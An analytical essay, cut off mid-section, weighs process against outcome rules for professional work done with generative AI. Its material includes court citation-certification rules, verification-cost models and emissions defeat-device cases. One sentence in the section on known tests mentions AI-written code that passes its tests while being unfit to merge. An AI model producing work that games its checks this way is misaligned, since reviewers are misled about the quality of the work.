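# Regulating how AI is used versus what it produces in professional work

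## Rules on process, rules on outcomes, and professional work

Regulators can prescribe how people do their work, or prescribe what the finished work must achieve and leave the method to them. Legal scholars and economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly in factories, cars and food plants. Since about 2023 the professions have faced it too, because lawyers, scientists, programmers, doctors and auditors now use generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request. Courts, journals, software projects and regulators have responded with rules of both kinds. Some rules ban AI, or require people to declare its use or check its output. Others don't mention AI and penalise faulty work, regardless of who or what produced it.

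In 2026 the federal appeals court in Denver, the Tenth Circuit, applied a rule on outcomes and then adopted one on process. In February it ordered a lawyer to pay the opposing side $1,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. According to The Denver Gazette's *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026), the judges relied on the existing prohibition on frivolous arguments, which applies equally to a lawyer who invents cases unaided. The new rule, adopted in November, requires lawyers and people who represent themselves to certify, from the start of 2027, that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they do not comply, the court can strike the document, treat the affected issue as waived, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine. A lawyer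 who certifies a check that nobody made breaches the new rule even if every citation is genuine, whereas the February penalty depended on a false citation.

### Four kinds of rule

Car regulation is the usual example. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) contrasts a rule that new cars must have a specific type of catalytic converter, the device that makes exhaust less toxic, with a rule that new cars must meet an emission standard. The converter requirement is a process rule because it fixes the method, while the emission standard is an outcome rule because it fixes a result and lets engineers choose how to reach it. A ban on AI and a compulsory human check are both process rules. Regulatory scholars generally call process rules "means-based", "design" or "technology-based" standards, and outcome rules "performance-based" standards.

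A management rule makes an organisation plan, document and monitor its own controls. Meat processing is the best-known case. American inspectors used to rely on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry firms to run a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe in detail. The firm lists what could go wrong at each stage of processing and picks the points where it can control the danger. It sets a limit for each of those points, decides how often to test, writes down what it will do when a test fails, and keeps records that inspectors may read. The department does not choose the limits or the equipment. (Some authors call rules of this type "process-based", which invites confusion with process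 rules proper.)

A disclosure rule requires people to state something, such as the ingredients on a food packet or the use of AI in a document, and restricts nothing else. Courts seldom impose one alone. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* includes model wording for lawyers who did not use generative AI. Those who did must also certify that a person reviewed the AI's language for accuracy and that the cited authorities are real. A certification is a signed statement that someone carried out a required step. By February 2024, American judges' rules varied widely. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) found one judge in Ohio who prohibited AI, except for information from legal search engines, and another judge who required lawyers to disclose any AI tool they used for research or drafting. Other judges required a certification,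 both disclosure and certification, or nothing.

### Planning, acting, output

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage at which they intervene in an organisation's activity. Management rules intervene at the planning stage, process rules at the acting stage and outcome rules at the output stage, though all three ultimately aim to change the output. For a legal brief, planning would cover the law firm's AI policy and staff training, acting would cover drafting the brief and checking its citations, and the output would be the brief that reaches the judge.

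Where disclosure rules fit in this scheme depends on their purpose, according to Coglianese and Lazer. If the aim is to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal, and a regulator can either dictate the wording of a label or require that readers end up informed. If the aim is to make managers notice what their organisation is doing, disclosure is a basic management rule. A court order to declare AI use could fit either description, since it may help the judge decide which filings to examine more closely or make the lawyer pause before signing. The purpose affects how to judge whether the rule works, because a declaration that no judge uses could still have made lawyers more careful.

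Actual rules also don't divide neatly into these two types. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises a workshop at which researchers and officials from a dozen agencies concluded that process and outcome rules are better seen as the ends of a spectrum. A rule's place on it depends on how much discretion the rule leaves to the people it binds. For example, a railway could be required to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both rules specify a result, but the second leaves much less for the railway to decide, and less for the inspector. Many regulators also combine the two types. American passenger trains, for instance, must meet a standard for surviving crashes, and their operators must follow a prescribed inspection protocol.

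A narrow outcome rule can amount to a process rule. Montgomery and colleagues cite an American court that saw little difference between requiring that a driver can see in the dark and requiring that the car have lights. They reply that the judges lacked imagination, because an infrared system may one day be cheaper than headlamps, and only the first rule would permit it. Similarly, if a court requires that every case cited in a brief exist, a lawyer's only sensible course has been to look each one up, so a duty to look them up seemed to add nothing. But software that compares citations with a legal database could satisfy a rule that the cases must exist without satisfying a rule that a human must check them. One Texas judge's form, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, also specifies how the human must check. Lawyers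 must certify either that generative AI will draft no part of a filing or that a human will check any language the AI drafts against print reporters or traditional legal databases.

### The usual case for each

The argument for outcome rules is mainly economic. Firms know their own operations better than a regulator does, so if they are free to choose a method, they can pick the cheapest one that works, and they have a reason to look for a better one. A process rule can lock in the technology of the year it was written. Since 1993 a presidential order has directed American agencies to prefer performance objectives where feasible. Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese set out this reasoning in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, but they know of no systematic study that compares the costs and benefits of the two kinds of rule on the same problem. The workshop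 participants had made the same complaint about a decade earlier. The official preference for outcome rules therefore rests on a plausible theory and rather little measurement. Outcome rules also depend on someone being able to find out whether the outcome was achieved.

Process rules have the advantage of clarity. Coglianese and colleagues note that some firms, especially small ones, would rather be told exactly what to do than pay to work it out. A point raised at the workshop was that a prescribed design may be the better choice where the stakes are high and a known technology works well. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that agencies may keep choosing design standards partly because they are easier to monitor and enforce. For example, an inspector can confirm that a catalytic converter is in place without measuring the exhaust. A process rule also applies before any harm has occurred.

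However, Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, the journal version of the workshop report, record the worry that a prescriptive rule can serve as a "fig leaf", since nobody may know what level of performance it actually delivers. A compulsory human check on AI output is open to this objection, because nobody can tell from the rule how many errors a tired reader will miss. The check is also harder to inspect than a piece of equipment such as a catalytic converter, because careful reading leaves almost no trace. Courts presumably ask for certifications because a signature is the nearest thing to an inspectable object that reading produces. Which kind of rule is preferable depends heavily on how much it costs to measure outcomes, and outcomes in professional work are costly to measure.

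### Why the professions regulate conduct

Clients often cannot judge professional work even after receiving it. A patient may recover despite bad treatment or die after excellent treatment, and a very good lawyer may lose a hopeless case. Economists call such services credence goods because buyers have to take their quality on trust. Inspecting the output would require a second expert to redo much of the work, so the professions have developed substitutes for inspection. Licensing controls who may do the work, and duties of care and ethical codes govern how they do it. A signature ties the result to a named person, and disciplinary bodies can suspend or expel members who fall short.

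None of this regulates process alone. In malpractice law, the branch of negligence law that covers professionals, a plaintiff must prove both harm, which concerns the outcome, and conduct below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. In the Colorado Court of Appeals' *Hanna v Nelson* (2026), a man had sued his doctor after surgery that he alleged was unsuccessful. The trial court dismissed the suit, partly because the complaint did not state a valid claim and partly because the patient had not filed a "certificate of review", in which a Colorado plaintiff confirms that a qualified expert has reviewed the case and found it to have some substance. The appeals court upheld the refusal to reopen the case. The law here does not let a layperson, or even a judge, infer carelessness from a disappointing operation alone.

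Signatures in court work similarly. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its claims rest on an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances. That is a duty about process, although courts normally enforce it after a defect in the output has come to light. Florida now explicitly combines process and outcome rules. Signers there already represented that they had read the document, which is a matter of process, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that they were not filing it for delay. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026) added a representation that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which is an outcome rule because it doesn't mention effort or belief. The court adopted it to replace a patchwork of local orders on AI disclosure and certification, and it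 barred Florida's lower courts from imposing such requirements.

Some lawyers think the existing duties were already sufficient. *Rule 11 Is enough*, an opinion article in the legal newspaper Law Week Colorado, points out that the court in *Mata v. Avianca* sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 for filing AI-generated text they had failed to verify, and that no AI-labelling rule was needed to catch them. This is a fair point about punishment but a weaker one about prevention, since people who had not caused the problem first had to find the false cases.

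### What generative AI changes

Verification cost is the labour a client, court, reviewer or regulator needs to find out whether finished work is correct. It has always existed in the professions, but until recently the effort of writing limited it. A well-organised brief took many hours, and someone who had put in those hours had usually read the cases, so fluency was weak evidence of care. Generative AI removes much of the effort of producing polished work, and with it most of that evidence. The Florida court described the result as content that "appears plausible but is in fact inaccurate".

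Checking also takes less work now that software can do part of it. A database search can confirm that a case exists, but confirming that the case supports the argument takes a reader who understands both. If the author skips this work, the reader has to do it. Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026), a trial-level court, raised this concern first in one passage of an order on AI, saying that a court "should not have to parse case citations" to learn whether cases exist. A process rule can be understood as an attempt to shift the checking back to the person who files the work.

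How people evade a rule depends on what it requires. Concealment, which means hiding the use of AI or hiding that one skipped a required step, defeats bans and disclosure rules and is hardest to detect when the work is good. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas provides for sanctions where a judge has "good reason to suspect" that a filing relied on generative AI in breach of its order. A judge will rarely have such a reason unless something is wrong with the text, and an outcome rule might have caught that anyway.

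Sham compliance means carrying out a required step in form only, for example by approving AI output without reading it. Gary Sasso, a lawyer, anticipated a version of this in November 2023, when the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, was considering a certification rule. In an email among the comments published by Courthouse News (2024), he objected that a firm could have ChatGPT write the whole brief, ask a first-year lawyer to confirm that the cited cases exist and that the brief describes them accurately, and then certify its accuracy. He called the proposal "almost worse than no policy at all". The junior lawyer's check is useful, but the certificate falsely suggests that a professional has thought about the argument.

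The corresponding way to get around an outcome rule is to game the measure, so that the work passes the test but fails the rule's purpose. Montgomery and colleagues explain that this is possible because an outcome rule consists of a general requirement, a criterion that stands for it and a test of whether people meet the criterion, and these do not always match. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa's post on a blog about chatbot failures, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of real cases. The corrected version would have passed a test for fabricated quotations. He headed the AI subcommittee at a firm that had written rules for using AI and trained over 200 of its staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, and the firm was not penalized.

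## When does the cost of checking outcomes justify a process rule?

If rules cost nothing to design and enforce, a regulator could choose any kind and do equally well. Coglianese and Lazer imagine such a government. It could write an infinitely detailed process rule, weighing the benefits and burdens of every device and revising the rule whenever technology changed. It could also set an exact tax on each unit of harm, or read every firm's plans and judge them without error. Real governments have to pay for research, monitoring and enforcement, so the best rule is the one that reaches a given goal at the lowest total cost, counting what firms spend on complying and what the government spends on choosing and enforcing the rule.

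### Cheap or costly to measure, alike or different

In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, those costs depend on two things. The first is how much the government has to spend to assess outputs accurately. A reliable proxy is enough, so a government that can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs doesn't need a detector on the chimney. The second is how similar the regulated firms are. A sector counts as homogeneous if most firms have similar operations and their technology stays fairly stable over time.

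| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs are cheap to assess | Outcome rule or process rule | Outcome rule |
| Outputs are costly to assess | Process rule | Management rule |

An outcome rule has the clearest advantage where outputs are cheap to assess and firms differ, because the government can measure the result and each firm can find its own cheapest way of achieving it. If the firms are alike, a process rule also becomes viable, because the government has to find only one good method to suit nearly all of them. Even then, Coglianese and Lazer expect outcome rules to cost less in general.

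An outcome rule is impractical where outputs are very costly to assess. If the firms are alike, the government can instead require a particular method and inspect for it. If they differ, any single method will be wrong for many of them, and the theoretical case for a management rule is strongest. Firms know more than the government about their own hazards, and a management rule makes them use that knowledge, though perhaps not well. For example, a Massachusetts law requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but it does not require them to follow the plans, and the public cannot read them. Firms will probably not carry out costly plans for the public's benefit unless the regulator finds a way to make them take the public goal seriously.

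Professional work with AI mostly belongs in the bottom row, because clients and regulators struggle to judge its quality. The column is less clear. Looking up a citation is much the same task for every lawyer, which favours a process rule, whereas hospitals and audit firms use AI in many different ways. AI tools also change quickly, so even a profession whose members all work alike is not stable over time, which would favour management rules. However, a management rule presupposes an organisation, which a lawyer who practises alone barely has and a person who represents themselves in court does not have at all.

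The framework also includes only the government's costs of assessing outputs. In litigation, opposing lawyers have their own reasons to look for errors and report them to the judge. The judge's cost of assessing a brief can therefore be low even if the total cost is high.

### Penalties for harm and penalties for acts

An outcome rule needs a penalty as well as a measurement. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, compares two ways of controlling accident risk. Liability makes people pay after they cause harm, so it is a kind of outcome rule. Safety regulation usually applies earlier and governs what people do. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

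Knowledge about a risk can favour either a process rule or a penalty for harm. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Shavell gives the example of an exposed live wire. If the government doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on it, a penalty for injuries makes more sense than one for exposed wires, because an injury is evidence of the danger. But if the government knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of a later penalty will hardly affect them, and the government should restrict the insecticide or at least warn them. Liability usually costs less to administer, because most careless acts hurt nobody and never reach a court. Shavell thinks penalising every dangerous act that could lead to an ordinary accident claim would plausibly mean at least a thousand times as many cases.

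The arguments for intervening before harm occurs concern money and detection. Shavell imagines an act that benefits a person by 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off if the person refrained. A penalty that applies only after harm must reach 500 to deter them, since 10% of 500 equals the benefit of 50. Someone with assets of 300 cannot pay that much. If the government fines every such act 100, whether or not harm follows, the fine will deter anyone with assets of at least 50.

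When offences are rarely detected, the fine needed to deter them is more likely to exceed what the offender owns. In the standard economic account, the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that the expected fine equals the harm. If enforcers detect one offence in ten, an offence that does 1,000 of harm should carry a fine of 10,000. A sole practitioner of modest means can make an error that causes great harm and is unlikely to be discovered. Liability insurance would help, but people who could never pay for the full harm have less reason to buy it.

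This is a good argument for penalising conduct, but it doesn't by itself justify a compulsory human check, because careful reading is hard to inspect. Shavell observes that safety regulators tend to concentrate on devices that are easy to inspect. They require hotels to install sprinklers, but mostly don't regulate whether people use barbecue grills safely, because watching behaviour continuously costs too much.

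Regulators can also combine the two approaches. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally advantageous. Regulators don't know enough about risk to set the right standard for everyone, and people who may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay have too little reason to take care. Florida's use of signed statements about both process and outcome fits this reasoning fairly well.

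### Measuring only part of a job

Even a well-enforced outcome rule can misdirect effort if it covers only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover. Some teachers may cheat. In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a teacher who had given geography students the answers to state tests to improve the teacher's own rating.

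In the model that follows, a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer sees only noisy signals of the results. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the signals. The combined gain to employer and worker is B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα, where t is the list of efforts, B(t) is their benefit to the employer and C(t) their cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of letting someone's pay depend partly on luck. It grows with the bonus rates α, the noise in the signals Σ and the worker's aversion to risk r. Holmstrom and Milgrom then mostly assume that the worker's cost depends only on the total effort across all tasks, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. It follows that the harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the bonus for the measurable task should be. Sometimes the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus at all. (This requires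 that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is plausible for most professionals.)

Fines for fabricated citations encourage lawyers to focus on the part of a brief that is easiest to measure. Very heavy fines could lead them to confirm that every case exists and spend less time on whether the argument is sound. This effect is probably small as long as checking a citation takes minutes, but it would grow if courts started to penalise every feature of a document that software can score.

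The same model gives a reason to restrict what people may do. An employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive, and Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that firms should limit personal business on company time most strictly where performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission is already a reason to keep selling. They write, "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives". A ban on AI can be seen as such a constraint, because it removes a tempting shortcut in work where nobody can measure the care that the shortcut replaces.

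Employers can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one person should be responsible for each task, and that the easily measured tasks should go to one worker and the rest to another. A law firm could, for instance, make one employee responsible for every citation and find some other way to judge the lawyer who develops the argument.

### An illustration with invented numbers

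Suppose a professional uses AI to produce a piece of work, and the result is wrong with probability e. Checking it costs the professional c and catches a share k of errors. If an error survives, someone finds it with probability q, and the professional then pays a fine F.

Without a check, the expected fine is e × q × F. With a check it is (1 − k) × e × q × F. The check therefore saves k × e × q × F, and a professional who cares only about money will check if

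k × e × q × F > c.

If e is 5%, k is 0.8, c is $100 and F is $20,000, then k × e × F is $800, and the check pays for itself when q exceeds 100/800, or 12.5%. An outcome rule is therefore enough in this example if more than one error in eight comes to light.

Now suppose the AI improves and the error rate e falls to 0.5%. Then k × e × F is only $80, and q would have to exceed 125% for the professional to do the check. No outcome rule with that fine can induce the check, even if every error comes to light. Yet if an error does $1 million of harm, the skipped check would have prevented 0.8 × 0.5% × $1 million = $4,000 of harm on average, forty times what it costs.

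In theory, a larger fine solves this. F would have to exceed $25,000 if every error came to light, or $200,000 if one in eight did, and many professionals could not pay the larger amount. Courts have often set fines far lower. The Tenth Circuit ordered $1,000 in February 2026, and a fine of that size would not by itself justify a $100 check even if the error rate were 5%. But F should include everything the professional stands to lose, such as clients, reputation and possibly the licence to practise, and for some people these other losses matter much more than the fine.

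A court can also get more deterrence from the same fine by excusing professionals who checked but still missed the error. Checking then saves them the whole expected fine instead of only the share k. The required q falls from 12.5% to 10% in the first example and from 125% to 100% in the second, which is still unrealistic. This also requires the court to find out afterwards who really checked.

Under a process rule, the incentive to check does not depend on the AI's error rate, e. Suppose checking costs $100, and the regulator audits 10% of work at random and fines anyone who skipped the check $2,000. Skipping then costs $200 on average, twice as much as checking, so the professional checks.

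The result no longer holds if a sham check costing $2 leaves the same record as a real one, because the professional can spend $2, pass every audit and save $98. If auditors recognise a sham with probability d, a sham costs $2 plus $200 × d on average, and a real check is cheaper only if d exceeds 49%. Auditors are unlikely to recognise a sham that often from a signature on a form. Raising the fine to $20,000 would lower the required d to about 5%, so harsh penalties for lying about a check can compensate for weak audits, at least when the professional can pay them.

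The regulator's own expenses also matter. If a second expert has to redo the work to find out whether it is wrong, at $1,000 a time, examining one piece in eight costs an average of $125 per piece. That is more than the $100 check it is meant to induce. Inspecting the record of a check might cost $50, or $5 per piece if auditors look at one in ten. In this situation the cost of verifying outcomes justifies the process rule, provided the record is honest. Most of this advantage disappears if opposing lawyers or customers find the errors anyway.

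A process rule can also require checks that are not worth doing. At an error rate of 0.5%, a $100 check is worthwhile only if an error would do more than $25,000 of harm. If the error rate drops to 0.01%, the threshold rises to $1.25 million, and the check on the $1 million risk is no longer worthwhile. Cheaper checking makes an outcome rule more likely to work. If software can do the same check for $2, the original $20,000 fine is enough at an error rate of 0.5% as long as more than 2.5% of errors are discovered.

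### Deciding whether to use AI and whether to check it

The illustration takes for granted that the professional uses AI. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who also decides whether to use it. The worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to AI, and s, the effort spent on verifying the AI's output. The worker succeeds unaided with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. Verification reveals an AI error with probability φ(s), and the worker then redoes the task by hand. The overall chance of success is

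(1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

The three terms cover tasks the worker does alone, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors the worker catches and corrects. The worker weighs the gain from success and the loss from failure against the time spent on the work, verification and any corrections. The employer cares about the same things but usually has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of that time.

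Workers in the model differ in how well they spot AI errors and in how efficiently they do the task unaided. Those who are good enough at spotting errors delegate to AI and verify its work. Among the others, efficient workers do the task by hand, while slow ones delegate without verifying. The payoff from delegating is linear in the amount delegated, so the best choice is always to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny change in a worker's ability, or in the AI, can therefore shift someone from never using AI to always using it, or from careful verification to none. Huang and colleagues regard such jumps as a general feature of delegation with costly verification. However, when they add a cost that rises more and more steeply with the amount of delegation, workers delegate part of their work and shift gradually between manual work and delegation. Some workers still delegate too much in this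 version of the model.

Better AI can make a worker less valuable to an employer. Under the paper's illustrative parameters, a worker succeeds 75% of the time unaided. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, who bears 30% of the worker's costs. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, a worker who cannot spot AI errors and whose labour on the task costs 1 does it by hand, because delegating would save 1 in labour but lose 10% of 14, or 1.4, in expected success. If the AI improves to 70%, that loss shrinks to 0.7 and the worker delegates everything. The employer then loses 5% of 26, or 1.3, and saves only 0.3 through lower costs. The worker's value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2, below the paper's threshold of 6.4 for a qualified worker. Once the AI succeeds about 74% of the time, the employer is no longer worse off.

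The worker in this example is responding sensibly to stakes that are smaller than the employer's, not being lazy or overconfident. The professional in the earlier illustration skipped a valuable check for the same reason. Training can backfire in a similar way, because a modest improvement in spotting errors can lead a worker to give up manual work before the skill is good enough to make delegation safe.

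Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician using a set of chest X-ray readings. Of 38 cases, the clinician read 17 correctly alone and 15 with the AI's output, and the AI alone read 14 correctly. A reading counted as correct only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The average time per case fell by about a third with AI. They estimate that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference between the clinician's scores could easily be chance, and they present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's parameters, not as a test of the theory.

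They also examine two incentives employers can offer. Giving workers a fixed share of the employer's benefit from success, which resembles an outcome rule, has different effects on different workers. Rewarding verification effort directly, which resembles a process rule, leads more workers to verify and narrows the range of abilities for which AI lowers quality. But this reward works only if the employer can observe verification, which it can't do when a sham check looks like a real one.

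### Experiments on accountability

All of these models assume that people calculate. Psychologists have studied how judgement changes when people expect to justify how they decided (process accountability) or to be judged by results (outcome accountability). De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) report three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, in which participants made judgements from several cues. Process accountability consistently produced better judgements than outcome accountability in simpler tasks, where each cue contributes separately to the answer, but had no such advantage in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Their explanation is that process accountability improves step-by-step analysis, which suits the simpler tasks, but does little for more holistic judgement. In two of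 the studies, the effects also depended on participants' analytical intelligence and thinking style.

If this pattern extends to professional work, a compulsory procedure would help most with tasks such as comparing a quotation with its source. But those tasks need a process rule least, because their outcomes are relatively easy to check. The studies give less reason to expect a benefit when judging whether a diagnosis or a legal strategy is sound, which depends on how a large number of facts interact.

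Other results are mixed. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking study in which a focus on process led to better decisions than a focus on outcomes and more often produced the best results. However, the title of a 2017 paper on judgement tasks by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, states its finding. Process accountability can also change how people respond to luck. In an experiment co-authored by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people accountable for their process reacted more strongly to close calls than people accountable only for the bottom line. They put less money into investments that had nearly failed and more into investments that had nearly succeeded. A lawyer who reacts the same way might become more careful after catching one fabricated citation,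 but overconfident after a run of good luck.

None of these experiments involved people checking AI output or signing a certificate, so they are only indirect evidence about professional rules. The review chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* also criticises the experimental literature for overlooking what an accountability system conveys to employees about how their evaluators see them. Employees may read a demand to document every check as distrust, and those who feel distrusted may do the paperwork and little more.

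### Conditions that favour each kind of rule

An outcome rule should be enough if errors are usually discovered and the professional's total loss from a discovered error is much larger than the cost of a check. A mathematical proof that a computer can verify meets the first condition. Penalties for bad work will fail if errors are discovered rarely or years later, or if the people responsible cannot pay for the harm.

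The failure of an outcome rule is not enough to justify a process rule. The required check must also prevent more harm than it costs, which becomes harder as AI makes fewer errors, and it must leave evidence that is hard to fake. One method must suit nearly everyone the rule covers. If it doesn't, a management rule is the natural alternative for organisations, though not for individuals. Some work may need a process rule because how it is produced matters in itself. For example, if a court wants a witness's own recollection, a statement drafted by AI could be accurate and still not provide it.

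An outcome rule needs a test that is hard to game. A cheap test makes q high only for the errors it can detect.

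## Diesel engines and leaky buildings: how outcome rules failed before AI

An exhaust limit is a textbook outcome rule, yet American regulators have more than once approved engines that passed the official test and then polluted far more on the road. In the 1990s the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested heavy truck engines in a laboratory, using a fixed 20-minute procedure that manufacturers knew in advance. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) describes the government's accusation that seven companies had exploited this procedure. They had allegedly sold about 1.3 million engines whose software kept nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, within the limit during the test. On the highway the software changed the engine's settings, and emissions rose to as much as three times the limit.

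The government put the excess nitrogen oxide emissions at more than 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, or 6% of that year's total from cars, trucks and industry. The companies, which made 95% of the heavy diesel engines sold in the United States, agreed to spend over $1 billion, including an $83.4 million penalty. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess emissions may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

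Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reported that the manufacturers continued to deny they had polluted illegally. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, took their side, describing the electronic controls as EPA-approved and ridiculing the idea that engines could "defeat" a standard by meeting it exactly on the EPA's own test. This objection is reasonable if the test is the whole rule, but the Clean Air Act also prohibited any device designed to defeat an engine's emission controls. That prohibition is a small process rule inside an outcome rule, because it forbids a method even when the engine passes the test. A manufacturer can easily evade it by hiding the device, which can be a few lines of code.

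Volkswagen did much the same thing in its diesel cars for nearly seven years. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing such software in about 499,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Coalition Comments on In re Volkswagen Clean Diesel Marketing* (2016). The onboard computers apparently detected the laboratory's monitoring equipment. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) that regulators found out only because a small non-profit had paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road. David Carder, who led the university team, had earlier belonged to a group that pioneered portable emissions testing as part of the truck settlement, according to Transport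 Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA*.

### Why a known test is easy to pass

Truck owners pay for the fuel, while other people breathe most of the exhaust. Changing when fuel is injected can reduce nitrogen oxides, but it tends to raise fuel consumption and can shorten the engine's life. *EPA's Regulation of Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2004), an article in the Administrative Law Review, notes that manufacturers "move last" because they design their engines after the EPA has announced its requirements. They can therefore see which driving conditions the test covers and give customers what they want in all the others. An engine with fixed settings would have to compromise between the test and customers' preferences, but an onboard computer can use some settings in the laboratory and others on the highway.

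A larger fine does little about this. If a single known test is the only check, the probability of discovering anything outside it (q in the earlier illustration) is close to zero. Volkswagen eventually faced a $14.7 billion bill, but that sum could deter only a company that expected somebody to measure its cars' emissions on the road.

The same reasoning explains why a little road testing can be so effective. Every car of a given model runs the same software, so testing two was enough to expose the problem in hundreds of thousands. Professional work isn't uniform in this way, so a fabricated citation in one brief is a reason to check the lawyer's other briefs but doesn't prove they are faulty.

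Firms can also pass a test but miss its purpose without deceiving anyone. American safety tests for air bags originally used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. Manufacturers designed air bags that protected a body of that size, and these killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. In *The Law of the Test* (2017), which examines the truck case at length, Coglianese and Nash argue that flexibility itself invites this behaviour. A firm that is free to find a cheaper way of reducing pollution can also look for a cheaper way of passing the test. Software projects now face a similar problem with AI-written code that passes its tests but is unfit to merge.

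### What the emissions regulators changed

Regulators had relied on laboratory tests partly because testing a truck already in use meant taking out its engine, which was expensive. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program*, from the transport research organisation ICCT, describes how the EPA worked with universities in the 1990s to develop portable equipment that measures exhaust while the truck is moving. The 1998 settlement then introduced a "not-to-exceed" limit for trucks in use, generally 1.25 or 1.5 times the laboratory limit, which leaves some room for the variability of real driving.

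The EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) made this a permanent programme. Since 2007 manufacturers have had to test their own engines on the road, and each year the EPA can select up to a quarter of a manufacturer's larger engine families for testing. The manufacturers pay for most of the testing, which saves public money but leaves much of the measurement to the firms under suspicion. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told carmakers that it would require extra tests to look for defeat devices.

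A less famous change dealt with faults that take years to appear. Cars' emission controls had to last 50,000 miles, and later 100,000. To show this, manufacturers drove test cars around a track almost continuously at a constant speed, measured emissions every 5,000 miles and extrapolated. The predictions were usually much too optimistic. ICCT reports that the EPA recalled over 30% of the cars made in the programme's first 10 to 15 years, many of them because parts had deteriorated or failed. From model year 2001, manufacturers could devise their own prediction method, subject to the EPA's approval, but they later had to check it against cars in use. If those cars failed, the manufacturer had to recall them and change the method.

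California also made manufacturers review their warranty claims every quarter. Once claims for an emissions part reached 1% of the vehicles in a group or 25 vehicles, whichever was greater, the manufacturer had to file a report. These reports alerted the state, at little cost, to faults that scheduled tests were not designed to find.

These repairs have not ended the problem. In 2020 the U.S. government accused Daimler of selling more than 250,000 diesel vans and cars with undisclosed control software and defeat devices, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* notes that the truck tests still did not cover driving at low speed with a light load, as trucks do around ports and warehouses. In those conditions the emission controls can cool below about 200°C and almost stop working. The group expected the EPA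 to add a low-load test.

The European Union has required on-road exhaust tests for new car models since 2017. Since 29 November 2026, newly approved models have also had to meet limits on particles from brakes and tyres, and electric cars have had to retain a minimum battery capacity (The Portugal Brief, *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles*, 2026).

### New Zealand's leaky homes

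New Zealand's building code also failed, though no secret software was involved. Until the early 1990s, the country's rules largely prescribed materials and methods. The Building Act 1991 and a new code, in force from January 1993, instead stated what a building had to achieve. Builders could propose "alternative solutions", which approvers judged using approved documents, tests and expert advice. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the government hoped for more innovation and efficiency in a large part of the economy.

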